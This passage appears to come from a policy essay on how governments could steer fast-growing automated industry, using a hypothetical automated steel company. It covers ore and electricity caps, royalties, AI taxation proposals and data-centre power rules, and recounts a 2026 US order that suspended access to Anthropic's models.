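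Robots are harder to control because their parts are like car parts, which dozens of countries make. China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots and makes around nine-tenths of the strong magnets in their motors. When in 2025 it restricted exports of these magnets and the metals in them, some foreign carmakers stopped production within two months. China could temporarily slow other countries' robot production in the same way, but an agreement that left China out would do little to control robots.

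Control over suppliers also weakens over time. Chips already sold keep working for years, and a country that can't buy the best ones can use older ones or try to copy the machines that make them. China's restrictions prompted other governments to pay for new magnet factories. An embargo might usefully delay a determined country by several years, but the delay would be shorter if that country had millions of AI engineers working on the problem.

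Concentrating world output in fewer countries could help in another way. Nordhaus calculates how much countries restrain themselves without a treaty, assuming that each suffers harm in proportion to its share of world output. Their combined effort, as a fraction of the ideal, is the sum of the squares of those shares. This is 10% for ten equal countries, about 12% for the real world, and 50% for two equal blocs, since each bloc would suffer half of the damage it caused. If the kind of growth race that Davidson's organisation describes left one or two countries with most of the world's output, they would have more reason to limit pollution. They might have less reason to limit their armies or their share of the Moon, because much of the value of those lies in having more than the other side.

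So an agreement among perhaps half a dozen governments could stop most other countries from building an automated economy quickly, which supports Shulman's view that a few great powers could force a slowdown. But it couldn't stop those governments themselves, which have the chips, the robots and the most to gain from using them. One of them also gave approval in the seabed dispute.

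## Choosing a means of steering and acting in time

A government that owns an orebody, or a group of governments that has agreed to limit automated companies, still has to decide what to limit and how. It needs something it can measure, an instrument that changes what the company does, and a rule that takes effect before the company grows too large to steer.

### What to measure

| Quantity | How an inspector can check it | How a company can get around a limit |
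|---|---|---|
| Land | Satellite images and land registers | Fit more machines onto each site |
| Ore | Weighing trains and ships, surveying the pit | Buy scrap, or mine in another country |
| Electricity | Meters on large connections | Build its own power station |
| Chips | Sales records of a few manufacturers | Smuggle chips, or rent computing abroad |
| Robots | Counting them on site | Build fewer, larger robots, or call them something else |
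| Profits | Audited accounts | Move profits abroad, or reinvest everything |

Ore is the natural place to start with a mining company, because it is heavy, comes out of the ground at a known place, and in most countries belongs to the state until someone mines it. An annual limit on ore also prevents compound growth. Suppose the steel company may mine enough ore for 400 tonnes of steel a year. At 4 tonnes a set, it can add at most 100 sets a year, however many it already has, because scrap from its worn-out machines only replaces those machines. A company that starts at the limit with 133 sets would have about 1,100 after ten years, compared with about 146,000 without the limit.

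Electricity covers more of the economy than chips do, and meters record its use every few minutes. A company with its own solar farm or gas turbines has no utility meter, but both are hard to hide from satellites. Chips are easiest to count before sale and much harder to trace afterwards. A limit on chips also weakens as better software lets the same chips do more work.

Robots are a poor thing to count because they are a tiny part of Binder's fastest-growing economy and nobody has a good definition of one. If the definition excludes self-driving excavators, companies will build those instead. Profits are the worst measure for a company that reinvests everything, because it may never report any.

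Ore and electricity work well together because a company would have to falsify two unrelated records to hide its growth.

### Six instruments applied to the steel company

The table applies six instruments to the steel company, which grows at 0.70 a year if nobody interferes. The numbers are illustrations.

| Instrument | Growth rate | Likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty of 20%, paid in steel | 0.55 | The company learns to build more cheaply and speeds up again |
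| Tradable ore quota | 0.70 up to the quota | The government sets the total too high, or one company buys most of it |
| Government permit for every new set, taking a year | 0.44 | Officials approve each set without considering the total |
| Human approval of every new set, taking a month | 0.66 | People sign whatever the software recommends |
| Public ownership of 40% | 0.70 | The company never pays a dividend |
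| Liability for damage | 0.70 | The bill arrives too late to matter |

A levy equal to the harm one mine does to another is enough to prevent a wasteful race, as with the two mines on the aquifer. Stopping growth requires a much higher levy. The steel company needs only a fifteenth of its output to replace worn-out machines, so it keeps growing until the royalty reaches 93%.

Levies are also sensitive to mistakes. Suppose a government wants growth of 0.10 a year and sets the royalty at 80%. If the company then learns to build a set from 2 tonnes of steel instead of 4, it grows at 0.25 a year and is 12 times larger after ten years, instead of the 2.7 times the government expected. A quota avoids this problem because the company can't mine more ore than the quota allows, however little steel each set needs.

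The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that quotas are safer when harm rises steeply with quantity, and that levies are safer when the cost of cutting back rises steeply. A quota therefore suits an aquifer that can run dry. But if companies can trade quotas, they will sell them to whoever values them most, which may well be the company that reinvests everything. The government would then need to limit how much of the quota one owner can hold.

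Permits and human approval give people a chance to refuse, but the workload grows with the company. If five officials can handle the steel company's applications this year, it will take about 165 to handle them in five years. The government could instead require approval each time the company doubles in size, which means about one decision a year, however large the company gets. Officials could then spend months preparing for each decision.

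Liability gives a company a reason to be careful by making it pay for the harm it causes, but fast growth weakens that reason. A company that expects to pay $1 million for polluted groundwater in ten years would have to set aside about $607,000 today if its money grew at 0.05 a year, but only about $900 if it grew at 0.70 a year. Requiring the company to deposit the money before it digs solves this problem, and American coal mine operators already have to post bonds for restoring the land.

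### Ownership in Norway and Alaska

Public ownership changes who benefits from growth, and two oil producers have tried it for decades. Norway taxes oil and gas profits at 78%. Companies can deduct their investments immediately from most of that tax, and the state refunds part of their losses, so it in effect pays for much of each well and takes most of the proceeds. The state also owns shares in many fields and two-thirds of Equinor, the largest producer. The money goes into a fund worth roughly $2 trillion that invests abroad, and governments aim to spend about 3% of it a year.

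Norway was much less successful at controlling the pace. In 1974 its government proposed keeping production below about 90 million tonnes of oil equivalent a year. By 2004 production was more than twice that.

The Norwegian tax would also collect nothing from the steel company while it reinvested everything, because the cost of new machines would cancel out its income. The state would have a claim to a large share of any profits the company paid out, but no say in whether it paid them out.

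Alaska has paid its residents a dividend every year since 1982 from a permanent fund. Voters created the fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution to set aside at least a quarter of mineral royalties. The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. People who depended on such a payment for their whole income would need it to be better protected.

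### Taxes for an economy with few wages

Governments in rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages, which automation could shrink. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) divides the problem into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of the output. Governments should then rely mainly on taxing consumption. Taxes on robots or computing used in production are a poor substitute because they discourage useful investment. In the second stage, AI systems own capital and use a growing share of output for their own purposes. A tax on human consumption would miss that share, so governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly.

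A *token tax*, which charges for the text and images that AI models generate, belongs to the first stage, and *Position* (2026) argues for one only in that stage. Korinek and Lockwood would apply the tax only to final consumers. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) supports taxing AI on a different condition, that office workers have begun to consider switching to manual jobs.

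None of these taxes would collect much from a steel company that sells nothing to households. Korinek and Lockwood's second stage fits it better, even if people still hold the shares. They treat the tax as a harvesting problem, in which taking more now leaves less capital to grow. In their model the best annual tax on the machines' capital is

1 − β^σ × R^(σ − 1)

Here *β* is how much people value next year's wellbeing relative to this year's, *R* is what one unit of capital becomes after a year, and *σ* is how willing people are to postpone consumption. If *β* is 0.96 and *σ* is 1, the tax is 4% no matter how fast capital grows. If *σ* is instead 0.5 and capital grows by 20% a year, the tax is about 11%.

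The steel company roughly doubles each year, so *R* is about 2. The formula gives a tax of 31%, which would lower its growth from 0.70 to about 0.33. So fast growth is a reason to tax more if people don't want to wait long for the benefits. The result is very sensitive to *σ*. A government that chose a 4% tax instead would collect an eighth as much at first.

Existing corporate taxes would need large changes to work this way. Korinek and Lockwood point out that deductions for depreciation and interest come close to exempting the normal return on capital, which a harvesting tax is meant to reach. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) adds that companies can shift profits and patents abroad.

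Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, put more weight on physical capital from the start. They expect AI software to become so plentiful that its share of income falls towards zero, while the share going to owners of machines, including computers and robots, rises towards 100%. A token tax might then reduce inequality for a few years and later collect almost nothing. For taxing a mining company, this focus on physical capital is more useful than a consumption tax, because the company can't operate without its machines.

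Growiec and colleagues favour either taxing capital to pay everyone an income, or *universal basic capital*, in which everyone receives a share of the income from capital. Owners would lobby against raising a fixed income as the economy grew, whereas capital shares grow automatically. But people must not be able to sell their shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. The survey also warns that owners could move their capital abroad, and mentions a proposal to base each company's contribution on its domestic sales. Under that proposal, the steel company would contribute nothing.

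A company could also pay its tax in new shares. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for equity taxes that would give the public part-ownership of AI companies. If the steel company issued new shares equal to 3% of the total each year, the public would own about a quarter of it after ten years. The company keeps all its steel, so the tax doesn't slow its growth, and the tax doesn't depend on a profit figure that the company could manipulate. But the public receives nothing until the company pays a dividend, so an equity tax needs a rule about when payments start.

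### Limits on resources and electricity

Taxes and funds divide the proceeds of growth, but *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that growth itself is the wrong goal for rich countries. The paper follows post-growth economics, a school that wants economies to meet everyone's needs within environmental limits. It recommends caps on energy and materials, "compute budgets" for AI, taxes on environmental damage, and turning the main AI companies into non-profit organisations with collective ownership.

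The case for caps rests partly on the *rebound effect*, the tendency of people to respond to greater efficiency by producing more. The steel company is an extreme example, since halving the steel in each set doubles the number of sets it can build. A cap on ore would limit how much ore the company could use, whatever it invented. O'Neill and colleagues also want to replace maximising with *satisficing*, or aiming for enough. The steel company would be satisficing if it built only enough sets to meet its customers' demand.

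Their roadmap doesn't set levels for the caps, and one country would find it hard to sustain them while its neighbours grew. But a government could cap extraction at a single site, or order a state-owned company to meet a target instead of maximising output, without accepting the rest of the post-growth programme.

Data centres already face rules on power and land that come close to a permit for automated industry:

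- The European Union has required larger data centres to report their energy use since 2024.
- A Texas law of 2025 covers new users of 75 megawatts or more. They pay at least $100,000 for a connection study, disclose similar applications elsewhere in the state, and must let the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency.
- Ohio's regulator decided in 2025 that new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.
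- Ireland's regulator decided in 2025 that large new data centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand, and that these generators must take part in the electricity market.
- Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, ended automatic approval for new ones in 2025. The county board now considers each application.

These rules mostly deal with reliability and who pays for the grid. None of them caps the industry's total size, and some could make steering harder. Ohio's rule discourages speculative applications but, like long computing contracts, gives companies less reason to hold back once they have signed up. Ireland's rule protects other customers from shortages but leaves the company with its own generator, so a government can't stop it just by disconnecting it from the grid.

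The Texas rule is the most useful model because it gives an outsider a working switch. A government could extend the rule to automated mines and steelworks and require the same switch on any power station those facilities own.

Singapore went further and stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, then offered a quota of about 80 megawatts. Much of the construction moved across the strait to Johor, in Malaysia. The pause limited growth in Singapore but did much less to limit the region's total.

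### How delay turns into growth

A five-year rule-making process is normal for a mining law. In five years, today's economy grows by about a tenth, while an economy that doubles every year grows 32-fold. The table shows how many times larger an economy becomes during delays of different lengths.

| Delay | Growth of 0.02 a year | 0.20 | 0.40 | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
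| 1 year | 1.02 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 years | 1.1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 32 |
| 9 years | 1.2 | 6 | 37 | 512 |

The newest detailed American input-output tables describe 2017, so they are nine years old. The Census Bureau collects the data every five years and, as Binder explains, the tables then take years to build. Five doublings would pass between surveys, and several more before the tables were ready. A regulator would instead need to follow electricity meters and ore shipments, and use the detailed tables to interpret them.

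The calculation also works backwards to show when to start. If *L* is the number of years a rule takes and *g* is the growth rate, then

size at which to start = size at which the rule is needed × e^(−*gL*)

Suppose a government wants a rule in force by the time automated companies use 10% of the country's electricity. If their use doubles every year and the rule takes five years, work has to start when they use 0.3%. Few legislatures would treat an industry that small as urgent. If officials draft the rule in advance and can bring it into force within six months, they can wait to start that process until the share reaches 7%.

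A law can also contain its own triggers. For example, a royalty could rise from 10% to 40% once metered electricity use passed a set level, without another vote. Companies might split into smaller firms to stay below the trigger, so the law would have to count everything under common ownership together. A badly chosen trigger could do a lot of damage before the legislature corrected it, which is a reason to let a court or minister suspend it briefly.

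### Emergency powers in June 2026

The United States tried a slow approach and a fast one within two weeks. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine AI models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

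Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls instead. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It couldn't separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

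According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 on 26 June. Four days later it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 was available to the public again on 1 July.

The order worked quickly because it relied on an existing law, though officials had to stretch that law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had concluded in three published opinions that remote access to software isn't an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to cover such access. A customer with staff in Canada sued. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear, while an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned the legal theory.

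The order was also blunt, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* calls it a blanket ban in practice. The letter didn't give details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the concern came from a narrow way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that other public models could do the same things. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, and outsiders had little to check its account against. Chatham House adds that restricting a model just before release doesn't slow the development of the next one.

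Emergency action changed the voluntary scheme too. OpenAI limited the release of its next models at the government's request, and got approval for a broad launch on 8 July. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no company could ignore such a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Officials completed the framework in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that they had not published it. In mid-October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

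Legislation moved more slowly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that senators were still negotiating a draft. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

When a mining company is growing fast, a mistaken pause has a much smaller effect than a late rule. If the government wrongly stops the steel company from expanding for 60 days, the company ends up about 11% smaller than it would have been. If a necessary rule arrives five years late, the company is already 33 times larger than when the rule was needed. This difference strongly supports an emergency power to stop expansion, but gives little support for making that power secret or open-ended. Officials who repeatedly froze one company and left its rival alone could decide which of them dominated the industry.

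Conner proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a transparent and fair process. Both proposals would suit mines if an emergency order stopped the company from building new machines but let the existing ones keep working. Anthropic could switch its models off and on again with little physical damage, but a mine may flood if its pumps stop. Steel deliveries would also continue, so ministers could give the order without causing a shortage.

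### Signs that steering is failing

The first sign is likely to be a regulator that takes longer to make a decision than the industry takes to double. Other signs are easy to measure if somebody starts keeping records early:

- The company's electricity use doubles while the weight of ore on its trains stays the same.
- Reviewers approve nearly every application and spend less time on each.
- Payments to the public rise in tonnes but fall as a share of output.
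- The company buys the railway or power station whose records inspectors use to check its own.
- The estimated cost of stopping expansion for a month goes up every year.

Some of these have innocent explanations. The company may have installed electric furnaces, or applicants may have learned what reviewers want. A regulator can test its reviewers by giving them an application with a serious fault hidden in it, much as airports send inspectors through security with fake weapons. It can also order a brief halt to expansion once a year to check that the company obeys. If a government is afraid to order even a one-day halt, it probably couldn't stop expansion in an emergency.

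### A choice for the steel company

Suppose the steel company has 100 sets and wants to expand on an orebody that the state owns. The local groundwater can support 3,000 sets, and the residents want a share of the income. Without any rule, the company reaches 3,000 sets in 4.9 years, so a law that takes five years would arrive about seven weeks too late.

A 20% royalty on its own would delay that point by only 16 months. Human approval of every new set, taking a month each time, would delay it by about four months. Public ownership on its own would share the income without protecting the water. The government needs a combination, and it can put one into the mining lease, which takes effect as soon as the company signs:

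1. The company may mine enough ore for 9,000 tonnes of steel a year, the output of 3,000 sets.
2. It pays 10% of its steel to the residents from the first day.
3. The state receives 40% of the shares in return for the ore.
4. The company needs approval to grow beyond 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 sets, and deposits money for repairing the groundwater each time.
5. The state can stop new construction for 60 days, and a court must agree to any extension.

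With the royalty, the company grows at 0.625 a year. If each of the five reviews halts construction for a month, it reaches 3,000 sets in a little under six years. It then makes 9,000 tonnes a year, pays 900 in royalties and uses 600 to replace worn-out machines. If it distributes the remaining 7,500 to its owners, the state receives 3,000 and the private owners receive 4,500. Including royalties, the public gets 3,900 tonnes a year.

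The private owners hold 60% of the votes and might prefer not to pay anything out, because 7,500 tonnes is enough to build 1,875 sets a year in a country with no limit on ore. The lease should therefore require the company to pay the state its share of the surplus once the site is full. The lease can't stop the private owners from investing their own share abroad.

The ore limit, the royalty and the approvals apply only within the country, but if the state owns 40% of the parent company, it also owns 40% of whatever the parent builds elsewhere. Shares in a local subsidiary would cover only the local mine. The government should therefore ask for shares in the parent while the company has 100 sets and still needs the ore.
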